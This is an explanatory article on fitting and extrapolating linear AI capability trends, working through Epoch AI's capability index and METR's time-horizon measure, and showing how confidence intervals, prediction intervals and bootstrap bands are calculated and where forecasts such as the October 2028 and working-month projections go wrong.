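# Extrapolating a linear AI capability trend: how to put intervals on the forecast, and what the straight line leaves out

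## Capability trends and the straight lines fitted to them

A capability trend is a series of measurements of how well AI models perform, ordered by the models' release dates. Several research groups fit a straight line to such a series and report its slope as a yearly rate of progress. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, fitted a line to the record-setting models released since September 2024 and got a slope of 14 points a year on its own index of general capability. Extending that line to a later date gives a forecast. Statistical methods can measure part of the forecast's error, but the rest depends on causes that the line leaves out, chiefly the growth of computing power and the help that AI now gives to AI researchers.

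AI capability trends are measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0% and 100%. No single benchmark can support a trend for long, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0%. On WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100%, although o3 is clearly stronger. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, with the best models near full marks, within one to three years. A line fitted to the rising scores before saturation would soon run past 100%.

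### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Ho and colleagues get around this by treating every score as the outcome of three hidden numbers. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and each benchmark also has a slope of its own (unrelated to the slope of the trend line), which sets how fast scores rise as models improve:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

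The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the current version of the index, compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 points. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model that improves from 140 to 150 points goes from 25% to 72% on it. An improvement from 160 to 170 raises the score only from about 96% to about 99%, a change that a handful of faulty questions could hide. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so scores climb more slowly and the benchmark stays informative for longer. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the best models cover those distances in eleven months and two and a half years, which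 fits the one-to-three-year benchmark lifetime.

Ho and colleagues estimated the hidden numbers by having a computer search for the values that came closest to reproducing 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, but the method works because the pairings overlap. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may share no benchmark that is informative about both, but models released in between link them because they were scored on some of the older benchmarks and some of the newer ones. The calculation does not use release dates, and nothing in the formula forces capabilities to rise in a straight line over time, so a straight line would be a finding.

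The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that raw scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has a capability of 1.81, and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI rescaled these values for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that the two models score 130 and 150. One raw unit therefore equals about 24 index points.

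The conversion also closely matches published values for other models. OpenAI's o3 has a raw score of 2.51, which converts to 146.7, and GPT-4 has 1.60, which converts to 125.0. Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI published index values of 146.8 and 125.8 for them. The factor of 24 applies only to the paper's raw scale, though. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian calculation, which uses a different raw scale and gives a range of plausible values for each model. It kept the two anchors at 130 and 150. The index has also grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

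Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and without a maximum, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. In the formula, this means that each extra point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. A gain of 14 points multiplies that ratio by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by about 3 on WeirdML.

This approach reduces a model's abilities to one number, which Ho and colleagues admit is not an accurate description. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number still accounts for 81% of the variation on average. It summarizes general ability reasonably well but is a poor guide to what a specialist model can do.

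### Task length as a measure

The other widely used trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

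METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to interpret a time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A stricter success threshold gives a much shorter horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and around 15 minutes at 80%.

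Time horizons doubled about every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, and the pace has since quickened. Plotted in hours, this growth is a curve that stays near zero for years and then rises steeply, and METR found that a straight line in hours fitted the data far worse than an exponential. Taking the logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line, because every doubling, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight, adds the same amount (0.69 in natural logarithms). The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

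There is a further reason to prefer the logarithm. Kwa and colleagues' S-curve is

success rate = σ(β × (log of the model's horizon − log of the task's length))

METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the log of the horizon in place of capability and the log of human working time in place of difficulty. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, whereas difficulty in the ECI is inferred from models' scores.

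The capability index and METR's time horizon move together. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's horizon from its index score with an R² of 0.85, and by their conversion, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 index points. A straight line on the index and an exponential in hours are therefore much the same trend in different units, and it makes little sense to ask which shows the "true" shape of progress. The agreement has become weaker evidence because Epoch AI now includes METR's horizons among the benchmarks that feed the index. METR's measure also has a ceiling, since METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

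### Fitting a line to the frontier

Most of the 264 models on the index are irrelevant to how good the best AI is. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their strongest ones, so the slope of a line fitted to every model would depend on the mix of releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI and METR both usually keep only the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher on release than every model before them. Claude Fable 5 qualified in June 2026 with 162.5 points, so Claude Opus 5, released in July with 161.6, did not.

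The filter leaves only 13 models in the fit that yields 14 points a year. A stretch without records adds no data, so it doesn't change the slope. On 1 September 2026, for example, the fitted line stood at about 165 points while the best score was still 162.5, and this gap had no effect on the slope. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis separately with the main numbered releases of three large developers, with the best score to date carried forward day by day, and with daily values interpolated between records. Its broad conclusions held each time.

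Fitting the line means choosing the starting height and slope that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances from the 13 data points to the line. Epoch AI's line rises from 137.3 points on 12 September 2024 to about 162 on 9 June 2026, a little under 25 points in 1.74 years, which gives the yearly rate of 14 points. OpenAI's o1 is about 1.7 points above the line and GPT-5 Pro about 2.1 below. The typical size of these misses, called the residual scatter, is roughly 1.2 points, or about one month of progress at the fitted rate.

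Such a fit gives two kinds of interval, which people often confuse. A confidence interval is a range for something the analyst is estimating, such as the yearly rate or the height of the line on a given date. Thirteen models determine the line only approximately, and more models would narrow the interval. A prediction interval is a range for one future observation, such as the score of the next frontier model. It covers both the uncertainty about the line and the scatter of scores around it, so on any date it is wider than the confidence interval for the line. More data cannot shrink it to zero, because even if we knew the line exactly, we would still expect the next model's score to miss it by a point or so.

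Epoch AI gives a confidence interval for how fast the frontier is moving and draws a separate prediction interval for the next model. The prediction interval is the right one for judging whether a new model has broken the trend. An analyst who uses the narrower confidence interval for this will report breaks that are ordinary scatter. Both intervals depend on the assumption that a straight line was the right thing to fit.

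### Naive extrapolation and its users

Extending a trend line without modelling what causes the trend is called naive extrapolation, often by the people who do it. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues described "naively extrapolating" their own trend. In November 2025, Ho and colleagues called their own forecast naive, which extended a rate of 0.55 raw units a year (about 13 index points) to October 2028. They also named two developments that could prove the forecast wrong.

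Ho and colleagues named two developments that could make a linear forecast wrong, in opposite directions. The first is a slowdown in the growth of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training models. Training runs have grown enormously, and if that growth slows, capability should rise more slowly. The second is AI's own contribution to AI research. If AI systems help to find better training methods, algorithmic progress could speed up, and capability could rise faster as a result. A fitted line includes the past effects of compute growth and algorithmic progress, since both continued throughout the years that supplied the data. Extending the line assumes that their combined effect will add as many points next year as it did last year, so the forecast does not adjust if either changes.

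People nevertheless rely on such forecasts, or on the measures behind them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, is addressed to US government agencies, Congress, national security officials, research funders and AI companies. It advises planners to use forecasts to prepare scenarios rather than optimise around a single date. It lists time horizons among the indicators to watch continuously, and proposes concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks unaided. For a trigger like that, the early end of the interval matters more than the middle, because preparation has to be finished before the capability arrives.

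AI developers also watch the slope for signs that AI is accelerating progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the index method to a mixture of its own and outside benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress attributable to AI, and in July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. A steepening line would be one sign of such an acceleration, but it could not show on its own that AI was the cause.

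## From a yearly rate to a forecast with an interval

The forecast is the line's current value plus the yearly rate times the number of years ahead. A line that was at 162 points in June 2026 and rises 14 points a year will be near 176 a year later. The interval is harder to calculate because some of the errors it combines stay the same size however far ahead the forecast is, while one keeps growing. Epoch AI's rate is based on only 13 frontier models, so the whole calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

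### The line and its scatter

The line has the equation

y = a + bt

where y is a model's index score, t is its release date in years, b is the yearly rate and a is the height of the line at whatever date counts as zero. Least squares has an exact solution for a and b. With m for the mean release date, it is

b = Sxy / Sxx and a = (mean score) − b × m

Sxx is the sum of (t − m)² over all the models and measures how widely the release dates are spread. Sxy is the sum of (t − m) × (y − mean score), which is large when later models have higher scores. The formula for a makes the line pass through the point at the mean date and mean score, so changing the slope only tilts the line around that point.

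Epoch AI publishes the release date and score of each model. The mean date is 5 September 2025 and the mean score is 151.2. Sxx is 3.39 and Sxy is 48.06, so the slope is b = 48.06 / 3.39 = 14.2 points a year.

| Model | Release date | Score | Height of the line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 137.30 | −0.66 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 141.02 | +1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 145.06 | −0.43 |
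| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.68 | +1.38 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 147.82 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 150.07 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 152.44 | −2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 154.07 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 154.96 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 157.14 | −0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 158.23 | +0.32 |
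| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 |

The misses in the last column give the residual scatter, which statisticians write as s:

s = √(sum of squared misses / (n − 2))

Here n is the number of models, 13. The squared misses add up to 14.7, and dividing by 11 and taking the root gives s = 1.16 points. Least squares fits the line as closely as possible to these particular models, so the line would usually miss a new model by more. Dividing by 11 instead of 13 corrects for this by subtracting one for each fitted number (a and b). With only two models, the line would pass through both, and the data would contain no information about scatter.

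### How well 13 models determine the rate

If the same 13 release dates had come with slightly different scores, the slope would have come out a little different. Its standard error is the typical size of that difference:

standard error of b = s / √Sxx

For the 13 models, the standard error of the slope is 1.16 / 1.84 = 0.63 points a year. More scatter makes the slope less certain, and a larger Sxx makes it more certain. When releases are spread evenly over T years, Sxx is roughly nT²/12, so doubling the period with the same number of models halves the standard error. Halving it within the original period would take four times as many models. This is a statistical reason to use a long history, but it holds only if the rate was the same throughout.

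The 90% interval for the yearly rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.796 standard errors, which gives 14.2 ± 1.1, or 13.1 to 15.3 points a year. The multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, the same 11 as in the formula for s. It is larger than the normal distribution's 1.645 because s is itself estimated from a few misses. A 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.2 and runs from 12.8 to 15.6.

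### Intervals for the line and for a new model

The height of the line on a future date t has two sources of error. One is the average level of the 13 scores, which chance could have pushed up or down as a whole. The other is the slope, and its effect depends on the distance from the mean date, because the line tilts around that point. An error of one point a year in the slope does no harm at the mean date, costs one point a year later and three points three years later. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

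interval for the line = ± 1.796 × s × √(1/n + (t − m)²/Sxx)

The prediction interval must also cover the scatter of a new model around the line. Adding the square of that scatter puts a 1 under the root:

interval for a new model = ± 1.796 × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/Sxx)

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a university statistics course, gives both formulas side by side.

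1 January 2027 is 1.32 years from the mean date, and 1.32²/3.39 is 0.51. The sum under the square root is 1 + 0.08 + 0.51 = 1.59, and its root is 1.26, so the 90% interval for a new model is ± 1.796 × 1.16 × 1.26 = ± 2.6 points. The same calculation gives the following 90% intervals for other dates.

| Date | Years from the mean date | Height of the line | Interval for the line | Interval for a new model |
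|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | 0 | 151.2 | ±0.6 | ±2.2 |
| 9 June 2026 | 0.76 | 162.0 | ±1.0 | ±2.3 |
| 1 January 2027 | 1.32 | 170.0 | ±1.6 | ±2.6 |
| 9 June 2029 | 3.76 | 204.5 | ±4.3 | ±4.8 |

Almost all the near-term uncertainty is scatter, so the interval for a new model barely widens between September 2025 and the start of 2027. The slope term overtakes the scatter term at a distance of √Sxx, or 1.84 years, from the mean date, which falls in July 2027. By June 2029 the slope term accounts for about four fifths of the sum under the root. After that, each year adds about 1.1 points, the margin of error of the yearly rate, to each side of the interval.

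A new model here means another record-setter released on that date. The best score already available could be lower.

### Why the interval is so narrow

At 14.2 points a year, 4.8 points is about four months of progress. Taken at face value, the calculation places the frontier of June 2029 within four months of its predicted position, three years in advance and from less than two years of data. Few people who follow AI would accept so confident a forecast. The arithmetic is correct, so the confidence must come from the assumptions behind it:

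- The true rate is one constant number from September 2024 to June 2029. Penn State allows the formula only for dates within the range of the data, and June 2029 lies three years outside it. Sarma and colleagues make the same objection to trend extrapolation in general, which cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A return to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without step-by-step reasoning would put the line at about 180 in June 2029, some 25 points below the forecast.
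- Each miss is independent of the others, so a model above the line tells us nothing about the next one. In the table, five of the six models from o3-pro to GPT-5.3 Codex lie below the line and the last three lie above it. Thirteen points are too few to show whether that is chance, but if shocks carry over from one model to the next, the errors accumulate and the interval should widen faster.
- The misses follow a normal distribution with the same spread at every date. Penn State warns that the interval for a new observation depends strongly on normality, much more than the interval for the line does.
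- The 13 scores are exact. They are estimates, and Epoch AI's own 90% range for a new model on 1 January 2027, which allows for errors in them, is almost twice as wide, from 166.2 to 176.4.
- The analyst knew beforehand which models belong on the line. Epoch AI started this series at the first reasoning models, having already found that progress sped up around then. The formula has no term for that choice.

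The first assumption matters most for a forecast three years out, because a change in the rate increases the forecast error by the size of that change every year, while scatter and score errors add only a few points.

### The October 2028 forecast

The naive forecast by Ho and colleagues uses a rate of 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years that adds 1.65 units, and they predicted a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. They describe the gain as three times the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

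The numbers are slightly inconsistent. GPT-5 has 2.65 units, and adding 1.65 gives 4.30, but a figure caption in the same paper puts the gain at 1.8 units, and an appendix gives the forecast as 4.5. The starting date probably explains most of the difference. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about 3.2 years before October 2028, and 3.2 × 0.55 is 1.76, which gives a forecast of 4.41. The discrepancy is minor on the capability scale, since 0.1 units is about two months of progress.

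With only a published slope and its interval, one can get a quick range by multiplying both ends of the interval by the number of years. Here that gives a gain of 1.35 to 2.01 units and, starting from GPT-5, a score of 4.00 to 4.66. Ho and colleagues seem to have done this, because their interval for the time horizon in 2028 matches these two scores. The shortcut leaves out the scatter of new models. It also assumes the latest model lies exactly on the trend, so the slope error grows from GPT-5's date instead of from the earlier mean date of the data. For the 13 reasoning models, the shortcut gives ±3.4 points for June 2029, while the full formula gives ±4.8.

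The interval also depends on the period the analyst chose for the fit. Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onwards because earlier data were sparse. When they added the models from 2019 to 2022, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46, and the forecast fell to about 3.8, below the entire original range of 4.00 to 4.66. Each interval is reasonable for its own set of models, but neither allows for the other choice of period.

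### The same interval in hours of work

Raw units mean little to most readers, so Ho and colleagues also translated their forecast into METR's time horizon:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the raw capability score, and the result is in minutes. GPT-5's score of 2.65 units converts to 181 minutes, which is between METR's older and newer measurements for that model (138 and 214 minutes).

The central gain of 1.65 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 1.65), or about 440. The low end, 1.35 units, gives a factor of about 150, and the high end, 2.01 units, a factor of about 1,700. The ends of the interval are about 20% from the middle on the capability scale, but in hours of work the high end is more than eleven times the low end. The interval is wider in hours because the conversion from units to hours is exponential, not because the forecast is less certain.

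Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They do not define a week, but their formula gives the horizon in minutes, so readers can work out the definition from the numbers.

| Raw score | Where it comes from | Horizon in hours | In weeks of 168 hours | In working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | GPT-5 plus 3 years at 0.45 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
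| 4.30 | GPT-5 plus 3 years at 0.55 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 4.40 | forecast in the main text | 1,920 | 11 | 48 |
| 4.50 | forecast in the appendix | 2,780 | 17 | 70 |
| 4.66 | GPT-5 plus 3 years at 0.67 | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

Only calendar weeks of 168 hours reproduce the interval's endpoints of 2.6 and 30 weeks. But a horizon measures human working time. For this reason, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later version of METR's time-horizon paper, count a month as 167 working hours. A calendar week therefore has almost as many hours as a working month. The forecast of "17 weeks" describes a task that would take a person about 17 months of full-time work, and the interval runs from under three months to two and a half years. Reading "17 weeks" as 17 weeks of full-time work underestimates the forecast by a factor of about four.

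The headline figure of 17 matches the appendix's score of 4.5, whereas the ends of the interval start from GPT-5 and add exactly three years. The middle value consistent with those ends is about 8 calendar weeks, so the difference between 4.3 and 4.5 units doubles the headline figure. The interval also omits the formula's own error. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to models with horizons of a few hours at most, and 440 hours is far beyond METR's 16-hour ceiling, so nobody has tested the relationship there.

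The formula also gives the doubling time. A rate of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6 each year, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give four months in a footnote and "around 5 months" in the main text. Five months corresponds to the slow end of their interval, 0.45 units a year.

### From a threshold to a date

Planners often start from a capability and ask when it will arrive. On a straight line, the error in the date is roughly the error in the score divided by the slope:

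error in the date ≈ (half-width of the interval) / b

The fitted line for the 13 models reaches a threshold of 180 points in mid-September 2027. On that date the 90% interval for a new model is ±3.1 points. Dividing 3.1 by the slope of 14.2 points per year gives 0.22 years, so the date is uncertain by about 2.7 months either way. A more exact method is to find when the edges of the interval cross 180 points. The upper edge crosses in early July 2027 and the lower edge in mid-December. The late side is slightly longer because the interval widens over time.

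Because the error in points is divided by the slope, a slower trend gives a wider interval for the date. At 6 points a year, the same 3.1-point error would amount to about six months. If the interval for the slope included zero, the interval for the date would have no upper limit, because a flat line never reaches the threshold.

The true crossing will also come somewhat later than the forecast date on average, because a score can pass 180 only when a developer releases a model. The 13 record-setting models arrived 53 days apart on average, and the longest gap was 104 days. Those gaps are not much smaller than the whole statistical uncertainty in the date.

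For time horizons the calculation runs in doublings. If H is the current horizon, H* the threshold and D the doubling time, then

time until the threshold = D × log₂(H* / H)

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), partly because new employees start to be productive after about that long. They estimated the doubling time D at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 6.5 doublings, which at 207 days each would take until about the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central date is later, in mid-2029, because they extended the long-run trend line, and o3 was well above it.

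To get the interval, the data were altered 10,000 times, for example by resampling the tasks or the models, and a forecast date was read off for each version. The spread of these dates gives an interval directly, without dividing by the slope. The 80% interval was about two years wide, but the paper gives its end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moved half the probability into late 2026 and 2027.

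METR (2026) later re-estimated the trend with more tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is five doublings longer, so the trend reaches it in September 2027. The interval for the doubling time gives a range of May 2027 to February 2028. Each day of error in the doubling time moves the forecast by five days, because five doublings remain.

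Errors in the two horizons, by contrast, shift the date by a fixed amount, however far away it is. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and using either end moves the date by four or five months. Changing the definition of the threshold also shifts the date by a fixed amount. Counting a month as about 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours adds just over two doublings, or nine months.

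The choice of period matters more than any of these. Using only models since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 89 days, which brings the date forward to February 2027. Epoch AI reported that about 5 index points corresponded to one doubling when the index launched. At that rate, 14.2 points a year means a doubling about every 129 days, which is close to the slower of the two estimates.

METR's update moved the central date for month-long tasks from mid-2029, as forecast in the 2025 paper, to September 2027, which is before the paper's 80% interval begins. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and doubts about how well the tasks represent real work.

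## Errors in the scores behind the trend

Least squares treats every score as exact. It uses 142.67 for OpenAI's o1, although Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7. Most of the other scores are less certain. The interval for Claude Fable 5, the last model on the line, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress at the fitted rate.

How much score errors harm the forecast depends on whether they are independent or shared across models. Independent errors push some models above the line and others below it, and the textbook prediction interval already includes this scatter. Shared errors do more damage. If the newest benchmarks inflate the scores of every model released in 2026 by two points, the line tilts upward, the models lie as close to it as before, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

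Many of the errors may be shared. Epoch AI's intervals imply a typical error of about 1.4 points per score. If those errors were independent, they would produce about 1.4 points of scatter even if the models' true capabilities lay exactly on a line. The observed scatter is only 1.16 points, though thirteen models are too few to be sure that errors are shared.

### Epoch AI's 500 versions of the index

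Epoch AI deals with this by repeating the whole calculation on altered data, a method that statisticians call the bootstrap. For its September 2026 forecast it went through these steps:

1. Produce 500 versions of the index from resampled data. Every model gets a slightly different score in each version.
2. In each version, fit a line to the record-setting models. This gives 500 starting heights a, 500 yearly rates b and 500 values of the residual scatter s.
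3. For a given date, centre a Student-t curve on the height of each line, with a width set by that version's scatter.
4. Average the 500 curves and read off the 5th and 95th percentiles.

As a formula, with F for the cumulative Student-t distribution:

chance that the next model scores below x on date t = average over the 500 versions of F((x − a − bt) / s)

Each version's curve may be narrow, but if the line is at 168 points in one version and 173 in another, the average of the curves has to cover both. A shared error moves many scores together within a version, which shifts that version's line, and the differences between the lines widen the band.

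For 1 January 2027, the central line is at 169.95 points and the band runs from 166.2 to 176.4. The band is 10.1 points wide, compared with 5.2 for the textbook interval. It extends 3.7 points below the line, or about three months of progress, and 6.4 points above it, or more than five months. From 17 September 2026, the band's lower edge is above Claude Fable 5's score, so a model that only just broke the record after that date would still count as unusually weak for its time.

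### Why the band leans upward

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals, most likely, judging from the published scores, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by always giving them 130 and 150. The errors in their raw scores still affect every other model's score, because Epoch AI uses these two models to convert raw scores into index points.

Epoch AI sets the gap between the two pinned models at 20 points, whatever the raw gap is. If the raw gap were 10% smaller, each raw unit would be worth 11% more points, and a model 20 points above GPT-5 would move to 22.2 above it. If the raw gap were 10% larger, the same model would move to 18.2 above. Equal errors in the raw gap therefore add 2.2 points or subtract 1.8, and both amounts grow with the model's distance from GPT-5.

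The published intervals roughly fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, with an interval of only 148.6 to 150.8. Below 130 points the intervals widen again and extend further down than up. GPT-4 scored 126.2, with an interval reaching 5.4 points below that score but only 3.9 above it. The forecast band is narrowest in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out.

The pins probably don't explain all of the tilt. The scores also determine which models set records, and Epoch AI's formula gives each version its own degrees of freedom, which suggests that the list of record-setters can change from version to version as models join or drop off by luck. Because the latest scores are the least certain, this selection should lift the recent end of the line more than the early end. The midpoint of the band rises faster than the central line, at about 14.9 points a year compared with 14.2.

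Epoch AI's formula also has no separate term for the slope error that comes from having only 13 models, which the textbook interval includes. The 500 versions differ in how well each model scored, so they do not show what the slope would have been if companies had released 13 other models. Adding the textbook term would widen the January 2027 band only from 10.1 points to roughly 10.5, but for a forecast to 2029 that term alone is more than four points on either side.

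An opposite flaw probably offsets some of this. The original scores already contain measurement error and resampling adds more, so the scatter within each version should exceed the true scatter. Epoch AI's band is at least 6.1 points wide, while the textbook interval is at most about 5.2 points wide up to 2027.

### Time horizons near the end of the task suite

METR's measurements have the same problem, more severely. METR computes the interval for each model with a three-layer bootstrap. Its current suite has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Each round of the bootstrap randomly draws families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the S-curve.

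METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the main developers of the measure wrote in a METR note that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.2 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

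The improvement lasted one model generation. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so the results put only a weak upper limit on the estimate. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval, at more than twice that length, comes entirely from extending the S-curve.

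Most of the 228 tasks add little information about the horizon of a model as strong as Opus 4.6. In a logistic fit, the information an attempt carries about the horizon is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. This product is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.02 when it succeeds 98% of the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and 94% of the time on those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. Repeating attempts helps less than one would expect, because the outcomes are not independent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of the pairings of model and task, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

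### METR's own ranking of the errors

The bootstrap changes only which tasks count. In March 2026 METR published a note that also changes other parts of the method, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6 as the example.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
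| Publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Errors in the human working times | perhaps 30% lower, anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| A penalty on steep curves, corrected in March 2026 | up to 20% lower after the correction |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of error, and its published intervals already allow for it. The intervals don't allow for the shape of the curve or for errors in the working times. Most of the alternatives give estimates inside the published intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring because the intervals are so wide. Nearly all of the alternatives also give shorter horizons for the newest models.

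Failures on easy tasks lengthen the estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered model is strictly better. Real models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the S-curve can only fit these failures by becoming shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

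METR is least sure about the working times. It estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses, which it uses where no usable timing exists, fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, because the extremes of noisy data are usually exaggerated. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method extrapolates beyond any data, and METR warns against relying on the exact number.

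A correction of that size changes the trend less than it changes the model's estimated horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. Getting from there to 12 hours in February 2026 takes 7.5 doublings of 141 days each, while getting to 7 hours 38 minutes takes 6.8 doublings of 155 days. Removing more than a third of the latest horizon lengthens the doubling time by only 10%, which is why METR's staff care more about the slope than about any single model. The forecast date still moves noticeably, because the extrapolation starts lower and climbs more slowly. On this simple two-point calculation, a horizon of one working month arrives in late December 2027 instead of late July.

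### A suite that runs out

METR's suite has been close to saturation throughout 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR introduced the 16-hour ceiling on reliable readings in May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 then, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the strongest models.

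On 20 November 2026 METR published a successor, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models did much worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

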